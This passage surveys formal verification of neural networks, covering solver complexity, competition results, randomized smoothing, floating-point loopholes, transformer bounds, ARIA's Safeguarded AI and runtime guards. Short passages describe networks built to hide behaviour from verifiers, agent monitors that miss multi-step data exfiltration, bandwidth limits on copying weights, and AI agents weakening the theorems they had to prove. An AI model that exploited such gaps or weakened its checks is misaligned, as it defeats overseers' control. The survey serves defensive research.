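| Not negative | Negative | x₁ + x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Not negative | x₁ − x₂ | 2 |
| Negative | Negative | 0 | 0 |

The maximum is 2, which the network reaches at x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, so y never exceeds 2.5.

Branch and bound combines splitting with bounds that take less computation. If x₁ + x₂ is negative, the first ReLU is 0 and y is ReLU(x₁ − x₂), which is at most 2 by interval bounds. Only the half where x₁ + x₂ is nonnegative has to be split again, so the proof has three cases instead of four.

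### Up to 2ⁿ cases

A ReLU is undecided if its input can be positive or negative within the region. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so n of them can require 2ⁿ cases. For 300 units, that is about 2 × 10^90. The actual number of cases is usually far smaller, because many units never change sign within a small region and quickly computed bounds settle many cases early.

No known method avoids the exponential worst case. Katz and colleagues proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. Anyone can check a proposed counterexample quickly by running the network on it. But a method that could always quickly find a counterexample, or show that none exists, would also solve thousands of other problems that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

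The reason is that a network can encode a logical puzzle. Suppose the inputs a, b and c are 1 for true and 0 for false. The condition "a or b or not c" fails only if a and b are 0 and c is 1. In that case ReLU(c − a − b) is 1, and in the other seven cases it is 0. If a network adds up one such unit for each condition, its output is 0 exactly when all the conditions hold. A second output uses the term x − ReLU(2x − 1), which is 0 only when x is 0 or 1, to exclude inputs between those values. Both outputs can then be 0 exactly when the puzzle has a solution, and deciding whether it has one is a standard NP-complete problem. The 2026 competition included 100 networks that encode puzzles in a similar way, with up to 100 variables, and four tools answered all 100 correctly. Like ordinary solvers, these tools typically perform better than the worst case would suggest.

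A verifier is sound if everything it reports as proved is true, and complete if it can prove every true property. According to *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), tools for large networks are usually sound but incomplete, so they may give no answer.

### From 20 units to 138 million parameters

Luca Pulina and Armando Tacchella published one of the first verifiers for neural networks in 2010. Before Reluplex, such tools could handle only very small networks, such as those with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Katz and colleagues used Reluplex to verify properties of 45 ACAS Xu networks with 300 ReLU units each.

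Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard way to solve systems of linear inequalities. Simplex starts with values that may violate some of the inequalities and corrects the violations one at a time. Reluplex likewise lets a unit's output temporarily differ from the ReLU of its input and corrects the mismatch later. It splits a unit into two cases only occasionally, and many units never need a split.

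The original ACAS Xu proofs took from seconds to days, and some attempts never finished. In 2026 the competition allowed 116 seconds for each of 186 questions about the same networks. Three tools answered all of them, finding 139 proofs and 47 counterexamples.

Much of the improvement came from combining bound propagation, which carries linear bounds through a network's layers, with branch and bound. The leading tool of this kind is α,β-CROWN, named for two ways of tightening the bounds. For an undecided ReLU, any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so the tool searches for the α values that give the tightest bounds. The β terms help it use the assumptions of each case. If a case assumes that z(x) ≤ 0, then a quantity g(x) is at most g(x) − βz(x) for any β ≥ 0. The tool can easily bound g(x) − βz(x) over the whole original region, and it chooses β to make that bound as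 low as possible. A graphics processor (GPU) can work on many cases at once.

VNN-COMP has compared such tools every year since 2020. Eight teams took part in 2025 (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 competition had 13 tools, which ran on rented machines with at most one GPU. Time limits ranged from about 20 seconds to an hour per question. α,β-CROWN came first, answering 3,164 of the 3,373 questions in the main track. Vibecheck, which two researchers had created in two months with Claude Code, came second with 3,108.

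The size of a network turned out to be a poor guide to its difficulty, as α,β-CROWN's results illustrate:

| Networks | Parameters | Time limit | Proved | Counterexample | No accepted answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 116 seconds | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 picture classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 seconds | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| Traffic-sign classifiers | 0.9–1.8 million | 480 seconds | 0 | 36 | 9 |
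| VGG-16 picture classifier | 138 million | 20 minutes on average | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 100 seconds | 123 | 0 | 77 |

VGG-16 was the largest network in the competition, with about 10,000 times as many parameters as an ACAS Xu network. But some of its questions allowed only one pixel to change, which probably left most of its units decided. The vision-transformer questions were harder partly by design, because they excluded pictures that a simpler method could verify. The traffic-sign networks use a function that jumps between −1 and 1 instead of ReLU, and no tool proved any of them robust on any picture.

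GPU memory is another limit. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) explains that the standard tools must fit a network's weights and the coefficients of its bounds on a single GPU. The paper adapts two techniques used to train large models to split this data across several GPUs.

### Certified accuracy

Robustness proofs are easier if developers train the network with the proof in mind. For one benchmark, Konstantin Kaulen trained picture classifiers in this way and gave α,β-CROWN up to 1,000 seconds for each of 10,000 test pictures:

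| Pictures and network | Permitted change | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
| CIFAR-10, wide | 2/255 | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, standard width | 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, wide | 1/255 | 41.89% | 28.35% | 4.01% |

The network trained to withstand larger changes mislabels over 40% of the unaltered pictures, so in this case robustness comes with much lower accuracy. The wide CIFAR-10 network may be more robust than its certified accuracy suggests. If every undecided picture were robust, its figure would be 74.61%, against 72.62% for the narrower one. Ladner and colleagues see the time needed for complete verification as a major obstacle to further progress.

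### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing avoids reasoning about the weights at all. Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter established its usual form in 2019. It makes a new classifier out of an existing network:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random noise to each, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the network on every copy.
3. Choose the label that the network gives most often.

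If somebody alters the picture slightly, the cloud of noisy copies moves with it. The old and new clouds overlap heavily, so the winning label's share cannot fall suddenly. Suppose the share is p, and a fraction p of a standard normal distribution lies below k. If the picture moves by a distance d, the share is still at least the fraction that lies below k − d/σ. That fraction is above one half as long as d is less than kσ, so the label cannot change within that distance. With σ = 0.5 and p = 84%, k is about 1, so the label is safe up to a distance of 0.5. At a distance of 0.25, the share is still at least 69%.

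The mathematics of the overlap is exact, but p can only be estimated from samples. If 100,000 noisy copies all receive the same label, one can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 99.993%, which gives a safe distance of about 3.8σ. The guarantee is therefore statistical, with a small, known chance of error. It also applies only to the smoothed classifier, which may run the network thousands of times to label one picture, and not to any single run.

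The method only has to run the network, so it works for networks too large for bound propagation. Cohen and his co-authors certified 49% of pictures from ImageNet, a large photo collection, at a distance of 0.5. In 2022 Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71%.

These figures are not comparable with those in the table above, because smoothing measures distance as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the table uses the largest single change. An ImageNet picture of the usual size has 150,528 colour values. Changing every one by 1/255 moves the picture by a distance of about 1.5, three times the certified distance of 0.5. The certificate still covers much larger changes to a few pixels.

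### Wrong verdicts

Most of these verifiers do not produce a proof that a small kernel could check, so users have to trust the whole verifier. The competition organisers generally do not know the right answers, so if two tools disagree, the one that reports a violation has to supply an input that demonstrates it. A correct answer earns 10 points and an incorrect one loses 150.

Eight of the 13 tools in 2026 gave at least one answer that the organisers counted as incorrect. Even α,β-CROWN had one, on a benchmark with deliberately hidden counterexamples. NeuralSAT had 94. Agate had 955, but its developer attributed the problem to a last-minute bug in how it wrote out counterexamples.

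False proofs can also go unnoticed. A tool called ACT reported proving all 200 of the vision-transformer questions, compared with 123 for α,β-CROWN, and received full marks. The benchmark's designers had removed nearly all the pictures for which they could find a counterexample, and they warned that the remaining questions might not expose an unsound verifier. A program that always answered "proved" would have scored just as well unless a rival found a counterexample. ACT's answers may be right, but it made ten mistakes on other benchmarks. Ladner and colleagues hope eventually to require tools to supply proofs.

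### Rounding

Most verifiers reason about real numbers, but computers round. In the common 32-bit floating-point format, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216, because the format has no room for the extra digit. Subtracting 16,777,216 from that gives 0, but doing the subtraction before adding 1 gives 1. GPUs may add the same numbers in a different order from one run to the next, so a network may give different outputs for the same input.

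Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, found inputs to an ordinary trained network that contradicted the robustness claims of a complete verifier. Many verifiers now allow for rounding errors in their own calculations, so they correctly bound what the network would compute with real numbers. But these bounds do not account for the rounding errors a computer makes when it runs the network.

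In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) demonstrated the difference with networks that recognise handwritten digits. They built the networks to behave differently depending on the precision or order of the arithmetic. One labelled 98.11% of test pictures correctly in 64-bit arithmetic but only 0.11% in 32-bit. Each of the eight verifiers they tested, including versions of CROWN, missed the hidden behaviour in at least two of the networks.

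An ordinary network is unlikely to fail this badly, because rounding usually changes its scores very little and changes the predicted class only when two classes are almost tied. The result is more serious for someone who gets a network from an untrusted supplier, because the supplier could hide a fault that a verifier would not detect.

Bentley's proof of binary search had the same gap, because it assumed unlimited integers. Szász and colleagues see a possible remedy if the deployed system always uses the same order of operations, precision and rounding, because a verifier can then follow the same steps. If the order can vary, the verifier has to allow for the worst one, and they suspect that finding it is intractable. Another option is fixed-point arithmetic, in which rounding errors have a known limit.

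Rounding also made it harder to judge the competition. Earlier rules accepted counterexamples that broke the specification's limits by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property while another "refuted" it, and both could count as correct. The 2026 rules require a counterexample's input to satisfy the specification exactly. If its output satisfies the specification only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that found it still gets its points, but the counterexample does not count against a tool that claimed a proof.

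### Transformers and language models

Transformers, the networks behind modern language models, are harder to verify because of a step called attention. To process a token, which is a word or part of one, the network computes a score for each token it can refer to by multiplying quantities that both depend on the input. It then turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. Attention can't be split into a finite number of linear cases, as a ReLU network can by fixing the sign of every unit. Simple bounds on products are also loose, and the errors can grow from layer to layer. For example, if u lies between −1 and 1, u × u lies between 0 and 1, but an analysis that treats the two factors as independent gives a range from −1 to 1.

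The vision transformers in the competition had only two or three layers, and their developers had replaced one standard operation with another that is easier to verify. The two networks labelled only about 60% of unaltered pictures correctly. α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases with a permitted change of 1/255.

In another benchmark, safeNLP, one task is to recognise when a user asks whether a chatbot is human. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers, and a small network with 128 hidden units then classifies the list. The verifiers examine only the small network. For each sentence, the benchmark provides the smallest box that contains the lists for a set of generated variations with the same meaning. A verifier must determine whether every point in the box gets the same label. The two leading tools settled all 1,080 questions, with 418 proofs and 662 counterexamples.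 But a counterexample may not correspond to any sentence a user could type, and a proof does not cover a new variation if the language model places it outside the box.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) reports guaranteed bounds on attention in the first two layers of GPT-2, a 2019 language model with 124 million parameters. The bounds hold for every input close to one of a few samples. The first-layer test used five samples and took about a second per sample. The CROWN method gave looser bounds on GPT-2 than plain interval bounds did, although it had done better on smaller models. A method's performance on small transformers may therefore not predict its performance on larger ones.

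Users of a language model usually want a guarantee about all prompts, not just those close to a sample. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^90 prompts of 20 tokens. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) points out that a verifier that can only run the model must try every one in the worst case. A verifier that uses the weights avoids this limit, just as a proof of binary search does not have to try every list. Some researchers hope to base such proofs on understanding how the model works internally.

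Limiting how strongly a model can react to any change in its input is simpler, but *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* argues that this conflicts with what language models need to do. The layers' limits multiply, so if each of 12 layers can at most double a change, the bound for the whole network is a factor of 4,096, which is too loose to be useful. Tighter limits on every layer would prevent attention from making the sharp switches between tokens that many tasks require.

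No published proof appears to show that a language model in general use will never produce a particular kind of harmful output, whatever the prompt. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead seeks a guaranteed upper limit on the probability of rare unsafe outputs, and argues that earlier work on rare behaviour gave only estimates without a guarantee. Plain sampling needs many samples to set such a limit. If none of n independent samples is unsafe, one can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n, so establishing a rate below one in a million takes about three million samples without a failure. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn in the same way as the samples, and an attacker chooses prompts differently.

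## What verified systems imply for verifying neural networks

The verified kernels, compilers and libraries differ greatly, but their proofs depended on similar conditions. People could write and read a specification of what the system should do. Programmers divided the code into parts and could state what each part guaranteed to the others. The surroundings, such as a processor or a disk, behaved regularly enough to model. A large trained network meets these conditions much less well.

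### Specification, parts and surroundings

seL4's specification has 4,900 lines, and a specialist can understand its main theorem in about a week. If a network controls a machine, people can often write something comparable, such as a minimum distance between two aircraft. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop at the University of Pennsylvania, describes safety as less well defined for chatbots and for systems that recommend medical treatment, because its meaning depends on context. A list of drugs that are dangerous together may protect one reader and help another to poison a relative. No property of the text alone separates the two cases.

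AI can help write specifications, but it often gets them wrong. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) surveys 38 studies on verifying agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out actions. When researchers had such models translate ordinary language into formal rules, the rules were usually well formed but often had the wrong meaning. For example, suppose an agent must never delete a file without the user's permission. If the formal rule only requires the agent to ask before each deletion, the agent could ask and then delete the file without waiting for an answer.

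CompCert's developers could prove each compiler pass correct separately because they knew what every pass had to preserve. A neural network also has parts, its layers, but nobody decided what should be true of the output that layer 10 passes to layer 11. Training adjusts all the weights together to improve the final output, so a single useful fact may be spread over thousands of numbers. A verifier can calculate bounds for each layer, but they tend to get looser from one layer to the next.

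Proofs about neural networks are also harder to update. Most updates to xv6 needed only small repairs to its proof, because most of the kernel's functions still behaved as before. Retraining a network may change every weight, and a proof about the old weights does not cover the new ones.

A kernel's environment is mainly a processor whose designers have documented its instructions. Even so, the xv6 researchers found 35 differences when they compared their machine model with emulators and real hardware. A chatbot's environment is harder to model because it includes the people who use it and whatever they do with its answers.

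### What cheaper proofs change

AI agents have made proofs about ordinary software much cheaper, as the xv6 kernel and the open-source libraries show. *AI with Authority, from Application to Silicon* (2026) reports that one person with consumer AI subscriptions built a verified system, from an application down to a chip design, in five weeks. The paper concludes that verification is now economical, but its author is a specialist in formal methods, and it does not claim that others would get the same result.

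Lower costs do not increase the size of verifiable programs in proportion. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* estimates the effect by assuming that effort grows with the square of the code's length. If seL4 took 20 person-years for about 10,000 lines, and AI makes the work s times faster, a program of n lines takes

20 × (n / 10,000)² / s person-years.

With 7,500 person-years, an old estimate of the work that went into Linux, people could verify at most about 190,000 lines of code without AI. The limit rises to about 610,000 lines if AI makes the work ten times faster, and to 1.9 million if AI makes it a hundred times faster. Linux has about 40 million lines. These estimates are based on a single kernel and leave out the work of writing specifications. They are probably too pessimistic for weak properties, since Anthropic and Theorem covered 123 libraries with hardly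 any new specification.

For neural networks, the gain could be much smaller. Each undecided ReLU can double the number of cases, so a computer a hundred times faster may handle only six or seven more undecided ReLUs. AI could help more by finding tighter bounds, which let solvers avoid most of those cases.

People must also decide what to prove, even if proofs take less work. *How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* predicts that AI will make specifications easier to write, but notes that people still "need to know what we want". In an article about start-ups that use AI to verify software, Cade Metz of the *New York Times* writes that designers can't foresee everything that will go wrong once people use an application.

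### Compact proofs

Some researchers try to recover the missing structure through mechanistic interpretability, which means working out how a network computes its answers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Jason Gross and colleagues tested whether such an explanation makes a proof shorter. They trained small transformers to pick the largest of several numbers. In the main experiment, the network had one attention layer and roughly 8,000 weights, and its input was four numbers, each with 64 possible values.

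There are 64⁴, or about 16.8 million, possible inputs. Running a network on all of them proves its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92% over 151 networks trained from different random starting points. This proof requires no understanding of how the network works, but each additional number in the input multiplies the computation by 64.

The explanation is that the network pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can use this by grouping the inputs by a few features, such as their largest number, and checking that in each group the network still gives the right answer for the least favourable choice of the other numbers. The work grows with the cube of the number of possible values, however many numbers the input contains. This proof guaranteed an accuracy of 98.45% on average. Proofs that simplified the network's calculations further took less work,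 but the best of them guaranteed only about 83%. The networks' actual accuracy was the same, so the gap between the two guarantees measures what the simpler proofs failed to capture.

Gross and colleagues call the main obstacle "structureless errors". Replacing a table of weights with a simple pattern leaves many small differences that follow no pattern, and a proof has to cover the case where they all push the answer in the wrong direction. A hundred errors of 0.01 could add up to 1, although their sum would typically be about 0.1 if they were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. The researchers suggest accepting estimates of the typical case instead, which would not be proofs.

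Wilson Wu and colleagues (2024) later applied the method to small networks that had learned to combine the elements of a mathematical group, such as rearrangements of five objects. Their proofs took about a third as long as trying every input, and guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) uses the tightness of such a bound to test an explanation of how a network works, since a mistaken explanation generally gives a weaker guarantee. Testing explanations may be the method's main use for now. The transformers in the original study lacked the additional layers that language models place between attention steps, and their task had a correct answer that was easy to specify.

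### Guaranteed safe AI

In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), David Dalrymple and colleagues proposed a more general framework with three components. A world model describes mathematically how an AI system's actions affect its surroundings. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier establishes that the system meets the specification according to the world model, either with a proof or with a weaker quantitative guarantee, such as a limit on the probability of failure. The world model needs to cover only the effects that matter to the specification, but where it can't be exact, it should overestimate the range of possible outcomes.

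Suppose an AI system controls a pump that gives a patient a drug:

- **World model.** The patient's body removes between 10% and 30% of the drug each hour, and the pump then adds a dose.
- **Safety specification.** The body never contains more than 50 mg.
- **Verifier.** It proves that the pump never adds more than 5 mg an hour. If the body contains at most 50 mg, at least 10% disappears within the hour, leaving at most 45 mg, and the dose brings the total to at most 50 mg again. The limit is therefore an invariant, provided the patient starts below it.

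The proof holds for every patient in the model, however the AI system chooses its doses. But if a patient with damaged kidneys removes only 5% of the drug an hour, the same doses could bring the total close to 100 mg.

Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro had argued for proofs of this kind in *Provably Safe Systems* (2023). Even a highly capable AI system can't do what a correct theorem rules out, whereas tests may miss behaviour that appears only in unusual conditions. People also don't need to trust the AI that finds a proof, only the proof checker. Dalrymple added in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that a proof checker is much harder to cheat than a set of tests. But a checker doesn't stop an AI from weakening the statement to be proved, as agents sometimes did when they worked on xv6.

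### Objections about the world and about harm

*Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that proofs about AI safety can at best cover rough approximations of the physical world over short periods. The dangers people worry about most, such as engineered diseases, involve human bodies and societies, which nobody can model or measure in the necessary detail.

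The strength of a guarantee depends on how likely the model is to be wrong:

P(harm) ≤ P(harm, if the model is right) + P(the model is wrong)

Suppose a verifier proves that the probability of harm is below one in a million if its model is accurate, but there is a 1% chance that the model omits something important. The proof then shows only that the overall risk of harm is below about 1%, and proving a tighter bound with the same model would barely lower that figure.

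Engineers can choose a model that allows more behavior than they expect to see. If the pump's model included patients who remove as little as 5% of the drug an hour, a maximum dose of 2.5 mg would keep them safe too, though some other patients might get too little of the drug. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn their models from experience, measure the error, and keep correcting it. But the error measured on past patients may understate the error for a new kind of patient. Engineers can also compare the model with observations while the system runs. A blood test showing 55 mg would reveal that the patient does not fit the model, perhaps in time to stop the pump.

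A commenter on the essay, apparently Omohundro, replied that engineers should design systems that can be proved safe. For example, no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will stop, but programmers can write programs, such as binary search, that are easy to prove will stop. This is a good answer where engineers control the surroundings, as they largely do on a driverless metro. They have much less control when an AI system's effects depend on what people do with its advice.

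Critics also doubt that anyone can specify harm. In *Safeguarded AI*, a 2026 plan for the British research agency ARIA, Nora Ammann gives the example of limiting how much a system may raise the probability of a harmful outcome compared with doing nothing. This avoids blaming the system for harm that would have happened anyway, but somebody still has to list the harmful outcomes. Doing nothing can also be a poor baseline. If a car is moving at 20 m/s and its controller does nothing, the car will eventually hit something, so a dangerous controller could still satisfy the rule.

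Supporters can reply that each application needs only a narrow specification, such as the 50 mg limit for the pump. That answers the objection for a pump, but a general-purpose assistant has no single task from which to derive the limits. Ammann treats the choice of acceptable risks as partly a social question, and ARIA has funded research on how the people affected could help make that choice.

### ARIA's change of direction

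ARIA launched a programme on this idea, Safeguarded AI, with Dalrymple as its director. Its original 2024 plan was to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should be used only through a "gatekeeper" that lets its outputs take effect only after they are verified.

ARIA has since changed much of that plan. In November 2025, Dalrymple said that AI companies' models were improving so quickly that ARIA no longer needed to fund a team to develop specialised ones. ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for that work to software tools for modelling and proof. According to Ammann, who has since become director, international agreement on gatekeepers has also become less likely. ARIA also cancelled a planned second round of projects on AI in physical systems, though existing projects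 would continue, according to the programme's web page, *Safeguarded AI*. One of the existing projects is modelling pharmaceutical supply chains, after interviews with more than 80 people who work in them.

The £59 million programme now concentrates on cybersecurity. ARIA is spending £22 million on eight projects to find out whether AI can help prove production-grade software and hardware secure, including code on Android devices and systems for containing AI agents. The programme runs until the end of 2027, and Ammann still hopes to reach energy grids and medical devices later. The change moves the work towards systems that people already know how to specify and model. ARIA's stated reasons for it concern speed and politics, so it is not evidence that guarantees for physical systems are impossible.

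### A proved guard around an unproved network

Engineers can leave a network unverified and verify a simpler component that can override it. Ammann describes such a design for physical systems, with a main controller, a monitor, and a backup controller that takes over when necessary. The proof covers the combined system, so it holds whatever the main controller does.

Suppose a network drives a car, and the guard can only apply the brakes. A car moving at speed v that brakes at a constant rate b stops after v² / 2b. At 20 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s², that is 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 m. The guard needs to maintain the invariant

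d ≥ v² / 2b,

where d is the distance to a stationary obstacle. While the car brakes, each metre it travels reduces both sides by one metre, so the invariant continues to hold until the car stops.

A real guard checks only at intervals. If it checks every 0.1 seconds and the car can accelerate at 2 m/s², the car could travel another 2.01 m and reach 20.2 m/s before the next check. Stopping from that speed takes 40.8 m, so the guard must intervene unless at least 42.8 m remain. This calculation doesn't use the network's weights, so it would be the same for a network of any size.

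On a wet road, the brakes might slow the car at only 2.5 m/s². The stopping distance from 20 m/s is then 80 m, and a car that starts braking 40 m from the obstacle hits it at about 14 m/s. The theorem is still true, but its assumption about the brakes is false. The guard could always use the wet-road figure, but the car would then have to keep twice the distance it needs in dry weather. The guard also needs the distance d to the obstacle. If d comes from another network that recognises obstacles in camera pictures, the guarantee depends on that network being right.

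### The analysis of ACAS X

Jean-Baptiste Jeannin, André Platzer and colleagues (2015) used this kind of reasoning to examine ACAS X in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*. The American aviation authority was developing ACAS X for large aircraft; the ACAS Xu networks belong to a version for drones. ACAS X takes its advice from a huge table that a computer produced by optimisation, so no engineer had written down a reason for each entry.

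The researchers modelled the movements of two aircraft and used a theorem prover to establish when a given piece of advice keeps them apart. The aircraft count as too close if they are within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The researchers did not try to verify how the table was made.

For example, two aircraft might be flying level at the same height when one pilot is advised to climb at 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. If the pilot accelerates upwards at a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared, the aircraft reaches that rate after 3.1 seconds and has risen 39 feet. Climbing the remaining 61 feet of the required 100 takes about 2.4 seconds more. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft will not come within 500 feet of each other horizontally for at least 5.6 seconds. If the pilot takes five seconds to react, that minimum rises to 10.6 seconds. The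 theorems also cover aircraft that are already climbing or descending, and several kinds of advice.

When the researchers compared these conditions with the version of ACAS X then in development, they found cases where its advice conflicted with their safety theorem. The conditions could also be used to check a neural network's advice, since they depend only on the advice and the positions and speeds of the aircraft. But the model assumes that the other aircraft keeps flying in a straight line at a constant speed, so the theorem no longer applies if that aircraft turns or starts to climb.

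### Guards for software agents

Monitoring during operation is also the most developed way of controlling agents based on language models. According to *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, it is the only approach with demonstrated use in production, but its guarantees cover only a single action or a short sequence of actions. A monitor might let an agent read a confidential file because its task requires it, and later let it send an email because sending email is normally harmless. To prevent the agent from emailing the file's contents, the monitor has to track where information came from.

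Blocking dangerous actions also doesn't ensure that an agent completes its task safely. In one study, agents that carry out transactions for customers did not reliably do so, even though a monitor stopped most individually unsafe actions. A car can usually stop and wait, but an agent stopped halfway through moving a booking may already have cancelled the old one.

Guards are easier to specify when the property concerns only computers. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) suggests verifying that network equipment prevents an AI agent from uploading more than a fixed amount of data, and also verifying the systems that log what agents do. Both run ordinary software, so the methods that worked for kernels and hypervisors should apply.

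For example, if a model's weights take up one terabyte and the building's outgoing connection is proved to carry at most one gigabyte a day, copying the weights out through it would take about 1,000 days. The proof doesn't require understanding the model's goals or how it works. The same limit would not stop an agent from sending out a list of passwords, which might take up only a few kilobytes.
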